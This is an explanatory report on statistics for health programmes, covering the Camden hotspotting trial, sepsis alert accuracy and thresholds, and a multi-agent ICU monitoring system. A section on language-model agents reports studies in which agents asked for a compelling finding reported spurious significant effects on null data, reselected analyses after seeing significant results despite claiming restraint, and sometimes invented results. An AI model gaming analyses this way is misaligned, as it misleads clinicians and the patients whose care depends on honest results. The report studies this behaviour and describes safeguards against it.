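Patients' chance of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined the programme than in the six months before. Without a control group, this would have looked like a major success, but admissions in the control group fell by a similar amount. Everyone had joined during a hospital stay and after at least one other recent stay, so their admissions were near a peak in the six months before joining. Compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before they joined, the same patients'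 chance of admission rose by 29 percentage points. An agent that compared each patient's admissions before and after enrolment could therefore report a major success or a serious failure, depending on which earlier period it used.

A comparison group chosen afterwards is better than none. *Effects of a Community-Based Care Management Model for Super-Utilizers* compared 149 people in an adaptation of the Camden programme with 1,130 others who had similar characteristics at the start. This comparison accounts for regression to the mean only if the other patients were also at a temporary peak, which matching on yearly totals can miss.

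One theory was that the programme failed to keep people out of hospital because the team hadn't got patients to a doctor quickly enough. Finkelstein and Cantor's team checked this by linking 561 of the trial's patients to records from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Within 14 days of discharge, 42% of the programme group had visited a doctor's office or clinic, compared with 27% of the control group, but there was still no significant difference in readmissions. The programme had improved care coordination, but that apparently wasn't enough for patients with such complicated lives.

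Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, looked for a benefit among patients who were likely to take part fully. They predicted participation from information collected before randomisation and applied the same prediction to both groups, which kept the comparison randomised. Among the 156 patients most likely to take part, 19.0% of the programme group returned to hospital within 30 days, against 31.2% of the control group. Four of the six readmission measures differed significantly between the groups in this subset, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.045, but none did in the full sample.

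The Camden Coalition's *Reducing hospital readmissions among individuals with complex health and social needs* presents this as evidence that the coalition's model works, but the evidence is weak. None of the six results remains significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a threshold of 0.008 for the smallest p-value and 0.033 for the fourth smallest. The researchers had also examined several larger subsets, and they chose their definition of full participation after the trial. The result is a good reason to run a new trial with patients who are likely to take part, but it doesn't show that the old trial succeeded.

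*Dosage and Outcomes in a Complex Care Intervention* (2023) compared programme patients who received more of the service with those who received less. Those who received more had fewer readmissions at 30 days (21.6% against 36.6%) and at 90 days, but the difference at 180 days was not significant. The study reweighted the groups to make them more alike but did not randomise patients to a high or low dose. People with stable housing and a working phone are easier to visit and may also be less likely to return to hospital.

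### How language-model agents choose their findings

A language-model agent can look at the data, try a few analyses and then decide what to report, so its tests are harder to count than those of a fixed program that runs a given set of comparisons. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured the effect of this flexibility with simulated data from an employment programme that did not change any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured at two points in time. The prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding".

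Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. An analyst who tested 18 unrelated outcomes once each would get at least one significant result about 60% of the time. The agents could also choose which participants to include and what to adjust for.

The researchers then gave GPT-6-Luna real data from three published studies, including a trial of a workplace wellness programme that had tracked employees' health and productivity. They shuffled the record of who was offered the programme, so any apparent effect had to be due to chance. The agent reported a significant effect in all 34 shuffled versions. This is the most relevant of the agent experiments to healthcare, though analysing a wellness trial is quite different from searching hospital records for at-risk patients.

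The false findings came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data, not from errors in the agents' code. When the researchers ran the agents' programs on new simulated data with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, about what a sound test should give. Some agents corrected for multiple comparisons without being asked, but that didn't help because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

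An agent's assurances aren't much use either. In a test with data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Agents don't always do this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently stuck to one analysis of data on the minimum wage. A more neutral prompt might also have produced fewer false findings, but a health programme that asks its agent to "find groups we should worry about" comes quite close to asking for a compelling finding.

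Instructions can also push an agent towards a particular answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three datasets covered red cards in football, a programming experiment and American political opinions, not health. All agents working on a dataset tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, while others openly encouraged a search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraging prompts than with the sceptical ones. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a much smaller difference.

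A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the analyses that passed still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. A second agent can therefore help catch bad work, but it is much less useful for deciding which reasonable analysis is right.

Human analysts disagree too. On the football data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 86% of agent analyses and 76% of 29 human reports concluded that darker-skinned players received more red cards. But 29 human teams take months, while one person with an agent can produce 29 analyses in an afternoon and show a colleague the best one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six models on one task, recommends running an analysis many times and with models from at least two providers. Runs that agree could still all share an error. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports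 that agents can make subtle statistical errors even when the question is well defined.

The output of current models still needs review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, none of which involved patient records. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let an agent judge its own discoveries.

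### Keeping chance findings out

The most dependable safeguard is to test findings on data that the agent did not search. If the programme tests the 65 findings from the first example on the following year's records, with the same 80% power, about 13 of the 16 real differences will pass again, but only two or three of the 49 false ones will. This keeps far more real differences than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which keeps about four using the first year's data alone, but it requires a second year of records. A programme that can't wait can split its existing records in half, though each half will have less power.

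Held-out records can provide an independent test of a finding only once. If the agent sees that a finding has failed, adjusts the age range and tests it again on the same records, those records have become part of the search. Held-out records also share the faults of the original data, so a laboratory feed that failed for the whole clinic will produce the same false gap in both halves.

Fixing the groups, outcome, period and test in a written plan before anyone sees the results prevents many chance findings. The order is hard to verify when the records already exist, because an analyst could run the analysis first and write the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the same weakness in research that uses language models as instruments, because anyone can try out an analysis on a public model before registering a plan. The solution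 given in its title is to register the plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A hospital can similarly date its plan and apply it only to patients who arrive later.

Exploratory searches can't follow a fixed plan, so they need a complete log. The software around the agent should save every query and result automatically, since the agent's own summary may leave out the failures. A form with fixed categories isn't enough. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran's team recovered from its agents' analyses didn't fit the team's prepared categories.

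Even a full log can't list the tests an agent would have run if the data had looked different. Gunsilius and colleagues address this by rerunning the agent on many small samples of the data and measuring how much more often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks good. In the simulated employment data, this correction cut false findings from 98% to 5%, using 640 reruns for each analysis. It also missed more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the increase 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

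Negative controls, which are tests where the right answer is known to be "no effect", require fewer resources. If reminder calls about blood tests seem to reduce broken arms, the people who received the calls probably already differed from the others. Staff can test the agent in the same way by giving it ten copies of the data, each with the group labels shuffled, as in the wellness experiment. If it reports an impressive finding in nine of them, an impressive finding in the real data is very weak evidence of a real effect.

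Agents that check the same measure every day need sequential methods, which allow for repeated looks. The simplest method divides the 5% significance level evenly among a fixed number of looks, so each of 30 daily tests would need a p-value of about 0.0017 or less. For monitoring with no end date, a cumulative sum chart is more practical. Suppose a clinic normally has 20 missed visits a week. Each week the software subtracts 22 from the number of missed visits, to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It notifies staff when the total passes 15. Starting from zero, weeks with 27, 29 and 28 missed visits would bring the total to 5, 12 and then 18, so staff would be notified in the third week. One week of 30 followed by a normal week would not trigger a notification. Staff can choose the limit by running the chart on past records from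 quiet periods and counting the false alarms, but a higher limit also delays warnings of real problems.

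## Why most risk alerts are false

An alert can be false even when the cohort is correct and the model has learned a real pattern. The outcomes hospitals most want to predict are uncommon, so a model that has a good detection rate and wrongly flags only a modest share of the patients who stay well still produces more false alerts than true ones.

### The effect of rarity

Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that causes organs to begin failing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on patients during their care. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) involved sepsis. The model's sensitivity was 60% and its specificity was 83%.

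Out of 1,000 such encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or about 25. It also flags 17% of the 959 encounters without sepsis, or about 163. Staff therefore get 188 alerts, of which 25 are true, a positive predictive value of 13%. Most alerts are false because the 17% false positive rate applies to 23 times as many encounters as the 60% detection rate.

With prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the outcome, the general formula is:

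PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The next table keeps Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | True alerts per 1,000 | False alerts per 1,000 | PPV | Alerts checked per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | 2 | 169 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 1% | 6 | 168 | 3.4% | 29 |
| 4.1% | 25 | 163 | 13% | 7.6 |
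| 10% | 60 | 153 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 120 | 136 | 47% | 2.1 |

The prevalence in the top row comes from two children's emergency departments, where *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports 1,114 sepsis cases in 331,061 visits after the hospitals introduced an alert. For true alerts to outnumber false ones, prevalence would have to reach 22%, or specificity would have to exceed 97.4% if prevalence stayed at 4.1%.

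Both the prevalence of sepsis and the model's specificity vary between hospitals. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis, but the positive predictive value (PPV) was 20% because the model's specificity was 96%.

### Setting the threshold

A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but it will miss more patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues measured this trade-off at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They ran version 2 of the model on live data from 198,494 encounters, 2.9% of which involved sepsis, without showing its output to staff.

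At a score threshold of 9, the model detected 82% of cases with a PPV of 11%. At a higher threshold, it detected 60% of cases with a PPV of 20%. For every 1,000 encounters, the lower threshold finds 24 cases and produces 188 false alerts, while the higher one finds about 18 cases and produces about 70 false alerts. Using the lower threshold therefore finds six or seven more cases but adds about 118 false alerts, or roughly 18 per extra case. This is the ratio that matters to a hospital considering a lower threshold, and it is much worse than the lower threshold's overall ratio of eight false alerts per true one. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

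Researchers often compare thresholds by their net benefit, the number of true alerts minus a weighted number of false ones. If a hospital would accept nine false alerts to find one case, each false alert counts as one ninth. The higher threshold then scores about 10 per 1,000 encounters and the lower one about 3. If the hospital would accept 20 false alerts, the lower threshold scores slightly higher, about 15 to 14.

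Even the threshold with the highest net benefit is useless if staff don't have time to answer its alerts. At the threshold of 9, 21% of encounters triggered an alert, so an emergency department with 200 visits a day would have 42 patients to check daily. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026) suggests that hospitals consider how many alerts clinicians can handle, as well as sensitivity and PPV, when they set thresholds.

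### The Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems

In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations using version 2 of its sepsis model, with 731 hospitals in total. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just switched to version 2: Michigan, MetroHealth, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) and six Emory hospitals in Georgia.

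Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The model scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and high scores triggered alerts to staff. The researchers counted a case as sepsis if clinicians suspected an infection, as shown by a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had clearly worsened around the same time. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

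| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Evaluations per true case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
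| Evaluations per true case, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Evaluations per true case, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect far fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUROC also does not reliably predict the alert burden. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than OHSU or Emory, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

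The model did worst at Michigan, where 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, partly because the patients who develop it are often already ill with something else.

In the last three rows, each evaluation is a single score above the threshold, so a patient whose score stays high for two hours contributes eight. For a team that rushes to the bedside, the relevant figures are the four-hour ones of 24 to 69, which are unworkable unless the hospital filters the alerts. The whole-stay figures of 4 to 8 suit a less urgent response, such as adding the patient to a watchlist.

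The warning times also make the model look a little better than it is, because clinicians often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition. When the researchers instead measured the warning time up to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the median ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At OHSU it fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4.

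### Cases the model misses

A sensitivity of 60% means that the model misses four in ten cases, but the true share is higher. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until the result of a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. Wong's team therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour before they had a result. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to 42%. The model gave no usable warning for any of them, though doctors may well have recognised many of them on arrival.

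The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have sepsis, hides this problem. It was 98% at Michigan, but a program that never sent an alert would score 96%, because 96% of the encounters did not involve sepsis.

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model missed more cases. Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in a study published in 2021. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of patients, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood research institute. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives its AUROC as 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A later study of version 1 at nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it performed worse at hospitals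 where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

Version 1 probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. Version 2 did much better in Dutta and colleagues' own data. Its AUROC stayed at 0.89 when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order.

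On the encounters in the four-system study, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Version 2 had about twice the PPV, but 74% to 87% of its alerts were still false, depending on the site.

### Counting hospital stays or counting predictions

Two honest evaluations of the same model can produce very different results because, when a model scores patients every 15 minutes, researchers can measure either whether it flagged a patient at some point before sepsis or whether each prediction was right when the model made it.

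In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis model at both the patient level and the prediction level, using 31,951 hospital stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. They ran version 2 of the model in silent mode, without local tuning, and used a threshold of 25.

The per-stay evaluation used one score from each stay. This was the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient did not develop sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

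The evaluation per prediction started two hours after admission and repeated every hour. Each check compared the highest score from the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday morning, drops back, and passes it again on Wednesday, three hours before sepsis begins. The evaluation per stay records one correct alert and leaves out Monday's, whereas the evaluation per prediction counts Monday's alert as false, as would the nurse who answered it. Half the patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert because they left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

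An AUROC of 0.62 is unusually low, even for a per-prediction evaluation. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight, both with locally tuned versions. The Tufts team also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis began early, and this method doesn't measure whether a model gives higher scores in the riskier early hours, which probably explains part of the gap.

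Evaluating a model per stay can also understate its performance. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than patients with sepsis had before its onset. A longer record gives more chances for a high score through random variation, so taking each patient's highest score made the model look worse. When the researchers matched the lengths of the records, the AUROC rose by 0.08 for the same model and patients.

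When alerts interrupt staff, evaluation per prediction is closer to what staff experience than evaluation per stay. A hospital that only wants a daily watchlist can reasonably rely on evaluation per stay, provided it compares similar periods of observation.

### How muting can hide a useful alert

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours after the first, mainly to limit alert fatigue. In the Berlin data, at a threshold that detected 80% of cases, the model would have produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis and 0.74 for each patient with it. A four-hour mute would have cut these rates to 0.14 and 0.18, removing about three quarters of the alarms in each group. Muting therefore reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

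Muting a patient's alerts after a check can also silence one that matters. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 6 a.m. A nurse checks her and finds nothing wrong, and the system mutes her alerts for eight hours. Her score rises sharply at 11 a.m., but staff get no alert until 2 p.m. Sepsis begins at 3 p.m., so they have one hour of warning instead of four.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop to early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and block alerts closer to its onset. The drop may overstate the harm, since a nurse who answered an alert at 6 a.m. may watch the patient more closely all morning, which the simulation doesn't account for. Still, a mute based only on time is crude. The system could let an alert through if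 the score rises well above its earlier level, and some language-model agents group repeated alerts into clinical episodes instead.

### One threshold for all ages

The same Tufts evaluation, counted per stay, shows how differently a single threshold can work for younger and older patients.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
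| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

Alerts were least reliable for the oldest patients, because the model flagged almost a third of those who did not have sepsis. This was true even though sepsis was ten times as common in that group as in the youngest, which should have made alerts more reliable. Patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of the stays and about 60% of the false alerts.

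In the youngest group, by contrast, the model missed about 35 of the 54 sepsis cases, although 54 is too few for a precise estimate. A lower threshold for young adults would find more cases but add some false alerts. Raising the threshold for older patients would reduce false alerts but miss more cases in the group where sepsis is most common. The model's AUROC in that older group is only 0.75, so no threshold will separate patients with and without sepsis well.

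### What counts as sepsis

Whether an alert is false also depends on how the outcome is defined. No single test diagnoses sepsis, so researchers infer it from orders, treatments and results in patient records. Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis, using thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
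|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, with an AUROC of 0.94, but its PPV of 5.9% was much lower than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. The same model at the same hospitals can therefore look strong or weak depending on which metric is reported. The model was trained on Sepsis-3, which probably helped it under that definition.

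The Adult Sepsis Event definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment. A very ill patient who stops antibiotics after a day because the doctor finds another cause could count as a case under Sepsis-3 but not under this definition. Studies can also apply the same definition differently. Wong's team and the Tufts team both used Sepsis-3, but Wong's team measured organ function with a full scoring system, while the Tufts team used a quick version of it.

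The dispute over version 1 was partly about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but called its definition, based on billing codes, "imprecise".

Definitions that rely on treatment also miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognises. Such a patient gets no culture or antibiotics, so she never counts as a case, and an alert for her would count as false. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert look correct. Wong's team found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, so such orders probably had little effect on their comparison. But all four systems had already been using version 1, so any effect of that model on orders would also be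 in the earlier rates.

### Which patients a better model helps

Prediction tools for outcomes other than sepsis have also performed disappointingly in ordinary use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools. The average AUROC was 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.76 for the end-of-life index, 0.70 for readmission, 0.65 for sepsis and 0.62 for missed appointments. Epic had reported almost the same figure for the Deterioration Index (0.80), but higher ones for the end-of-life index (0.89) and missed appointments (0.77).

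In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models. The objection is fair for sepsis, because version 2 did much better in the four-system study. But results varied widely between sites for every tool the researchers pooled, and a tool with a good AUROC still produces many false alerts. In one of the studies, the Deterioration Index caught half of the cases at a threshold of 41, with a PPV of 6%. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the PPV to 14% but reduced the share of cases caught to 24%.

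More complex software doesn't necessarily help. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 encounters. A machine-learning model called eCART came first, with an AUROC of 0.895. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, came second at 0.831, ahead of the other machine-learning models. The researchers' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART, but that gives no reason to doubt the result for NEWS.

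*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a later Danish study, examined which patients benefit from a more complex model than NEWS. It used records from 15 hospitals to compare NEWS with a machine-learning model that also included blood tests and medical history. The outcome was death within 24 hours, and the researchers weighted the data to account for patients whom treatment might have saved. The AUROC was 0.932 for the machine-learning model and 0.902 for NEWS.

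*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which covers about 2.1 million encounters. Measured by net benefit, the complex model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a low NEWS score (0 to 4) and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a high score (7 or more), or one extra death identified for every 128 high-score patients. Part of the difference arises because far more high-risk patients die, so there are more deaths to find, but that is also a good practical reason to use the complex model for these patients.

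A hospital could therefore use a simple score for everyone and a complex model only for the patients it flags. This makes the outcome more common in the group the model assesses, which raises the PPV, though by less than the formula suggests. At Mass General Brigham, 10% of patients admitted through the emergency department had sepsis. If the model had kept its overall sensitivity and specificity at the threshold of 9, its PPV among these patients would have been about 32%. Its actual PPV was 19.5% at the best-balanced threshold for this group. Many of these patients had abnormal readings whether or not they had sepsis, so the model had more trouble distinguishing those who had it from those who didn't. A staged system will also miss patients who deteriorate after the simple score rates them low-risk, unless it keeps rechecking them.

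### When a false alert may have been useful

Clinicians and vendors sometimes object that judging alerts by outcomes understates their value. Ruth Hale's alert was counted as false because she improved, but she may have improved because of it. An alert can also draw attention to a different problem. A patient with a high sepsis score may turn out to be bleeding, and a nurse would still consider that alert useful.

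Both surely happen, but prevention prompted by alerts can't explain most false alerts. In silent mode nobody sees the alerts, so they can't prevent anything, yet the PPV was still only 14.5% at Tufts and 20% at Mass General Brigham, at sensitivities of about 60%. Those figures fall within the 13% to 26% range that Wong's team found in live use. Staff sometimes avert an outcome without seeing an alert, which can make a silent alert false too, but in those cases the alert didn't help the patient.

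To test whether false alerts uncover other problems, clinicians could review the charts of patients who had false alerts and of similar patients who had none, without knowing which were which. They would record whether each patient needed prompt action, such as fluids, a scan or a transfer. The comparison group is essential because many hospital patients need such action at any given hour. If 30% of patients with false alerts needed action and so did 28% of the others, the alerts added very little.

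The review would change the overall picture only if it found that many false alerts were still useful. At Michigan, 163 of every 188 alerts were false. For half of all alerts to be useful, about 69 of those 163 (42%) would need to have led staff to something worth finding.

The most direct way to test whether a risk score changes care is to show staff the scores for a random subset of patients, hide the rest, and compare what staff do. The MARS-ED trial did this in emergency care with a risk score called RISKINDEX. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the score predicted outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition, with an AUROC of 0.84, but it changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients.

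## Language-model agents that monitor patients hour by hour

A fixed risk model scores each set of readings separately, regardless of the alerts it has already triggered. A language-model agent could do better by tracking a patient's course and not alerting staff to problems they already know about. ICUGuardian, an intensive-care agent from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, attempts to do this. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* describes how it works and where it fails.

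### One hourly cycle

ICUGuardian has five sub-agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A clinician first types what to watch for. The planning agent combines this request with clinical guidelines and the patient's current data to write a monitoring plan. For low blood pressure, the plan might list the readings to follow and the signs that the patient will soon need a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The planning agent checks its own draft, and the software then locks the plan. Locking stops the agent's goals from drifting, but the plan also stays the same if the diagnosis changes.

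Each hour, the system goes through three steps:

1. The state agent adds new readings to the record of the patient's course. It notes whether each measurement is getting better or worse, whether it meets a criterion in the plan, and which treatments are running.
2. The monitoring agent reads the plan, the updated state and the recent alerts. If it proposes an alert, it names the target (such as "vasopressor start"), the priority and the evidence.
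3. Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides whether staff receive the alert.

The code withholds a treatment alert if the patient is already getting that treatment. It also withholds repeat alerts about an unresolved problem, unless the state record contains newer evidence and shows that the patient has worsened. It allows alerts about new problems and about old ones that return after resolving. The table follows an invented patient whose mean arterial pressure should stay above 65.

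| Time | Pressure | Alert sent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 63 | Yes | New problem |
| 2:00 | 63 | No | Same problem, no worse |
| 3:00 | 57 | Yes | Same problem, now worse |
| 4:00 | 62 | No | Vasopressor already running |
| 9:00 | 74 | No | Problem resolved, drug stopped |
| 14:00 | 61 | Yes | Problem has returned |

A simple 12-hour mute would have blocked the alert at 3:00. The fixed rule relies on the state record, so it will also withhold that alert if the state agent fails to record the drop to 57.

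Of the two remaining sub-agents, one writes a summary every 12 hours and the other answers questions from staff.

### What the shared memory stores

The sub-agents share five linked files, which hold the plan, the patient's state, the alerts already sent, earlier questions and answers, and the 12-hour summaries. Timestamps and target names let the agent match an alert to the evidence behind it. Alerts and patient facts are in separate files so that the agent is less likely to mistake its own warning about kidney failure for a diagnosis. Each hour, for each measurement, the software gives the language model only the entries from the past six hours and up to eight from the six hours before that.

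An agent without a maintained record has to work out the patient's history again every hour. If it detects a pressure of 63 at 2:00, it may fail to connect the reading to the problem it reported at 1:00 and send another alert. The developers compared ICUGuardian with five single agents that could save notes but had neither the maintained record nor the fixed rule. Between 44% and 90% of the single agents' alerts about upcoming treatments were about an episode they had already flagged, compared with 21% of ICUGuardian's.

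The developers also removed parts of ICUGuardian one at a time and reran it on 50 stays. When prompt instructions replaced the fixed rule, alerts about single abnormal readings rose from 76 to 237, and the system found slightly fewer events. Without the state agent, it anticipated 52% of upcoming treatments, down from 84%. Without the planning agent, it anticipated 36%, less than the 40% that a single agent achieved with the same language model. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 25 treatments. But the gains also appeared when GPT-5.5 replaced the original model, Qwen3.5, which suggests that they come mostly from the design rather than a particular model.

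### Results on replayed records

In a replay test, software steps through stored records and shows the agent only what was on file at each moment. This one covered 100 intensive-care stays from three American databases, with 7,742 hourly decisions and 442 reference events that the systems were supposed to detect:

- 61 were new treatments: vasopressors, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis or blood products.
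- 175 were deteriorations defined by several measurements together, such as a rise in a score for organ failure.
- 206 were single measurements that crossed a limit, such as potassium above 6.

Each cell in the table gives the recall (another name for sensitivity) and then the number of alerts per detected event.

| System | New treatments | Several measurements | Single measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
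| Threshold rules | – | 85%; 45.3 | 72%; 18.3 |
| Threshold rules with 12-hour mute | – | 70%; 5.9 | 71%; 2.8 |
| Rules based on guidelines | 49%; 42.8 | – | – |
| LightGBM (machine learning) | 43%; 72.1 | – | – |
| Random forest (machine learning) | 23%; 35.6 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, single agent | 54%; 14.6 | 19%; 5.7 | 85%; 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 62%; 85.6 | 12%; 16.7 | 79%; 13.2 |
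| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single agent | 54%; 28.8 | 22%; 10.5 | 86%; 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, single agent | 31%; 26.3 | 6%; 6.6 | 64%; 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5, single agent | 41%; 35.0 | 13%; 9.9 | 78%; 7.3 |
| ICUGuardian with Qwen3.5 | 79%; 5.6 | 71%; 2.6 | 98%; 1.2 |

ICUGuardian needed the fewest alerts per detected event in all three tasks, but only the new-treatments task measures prediction. In the other two, an alert counted if it came within two hours before or after the event, so a system could get credit for detecting an event that had already happened. The threshold rules missed more than a quarter of the single-measurement events, largely because they checked only the latest reading each hour, while the agents also used earlier ones. A rule that checked every reading would presumably have caught nearly all of these events, so the 98% is weak evidence for using a language model.

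ICUGuardian's result for several measurements is more impressive, because it found about as many events as the muted threshold rules while issuing 319 alerts instead of 714. The single agents did badly on this task even though they had calculators for the relevant scores, probably because the criteria compare current values with earlier ones.

ICUGuardian detected 48 of 61 new treatments with 271 alerts, while the single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 38 with 3,253 alerts. The comparison may somewhat favor ICUGuardian. Its developers refined its prompts on 20 other stays, and they trained the machine-learning models only on records from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, then applied them to all three databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which might narrow the gap.

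### Missed treatments, unmatched alerts and wrong answers

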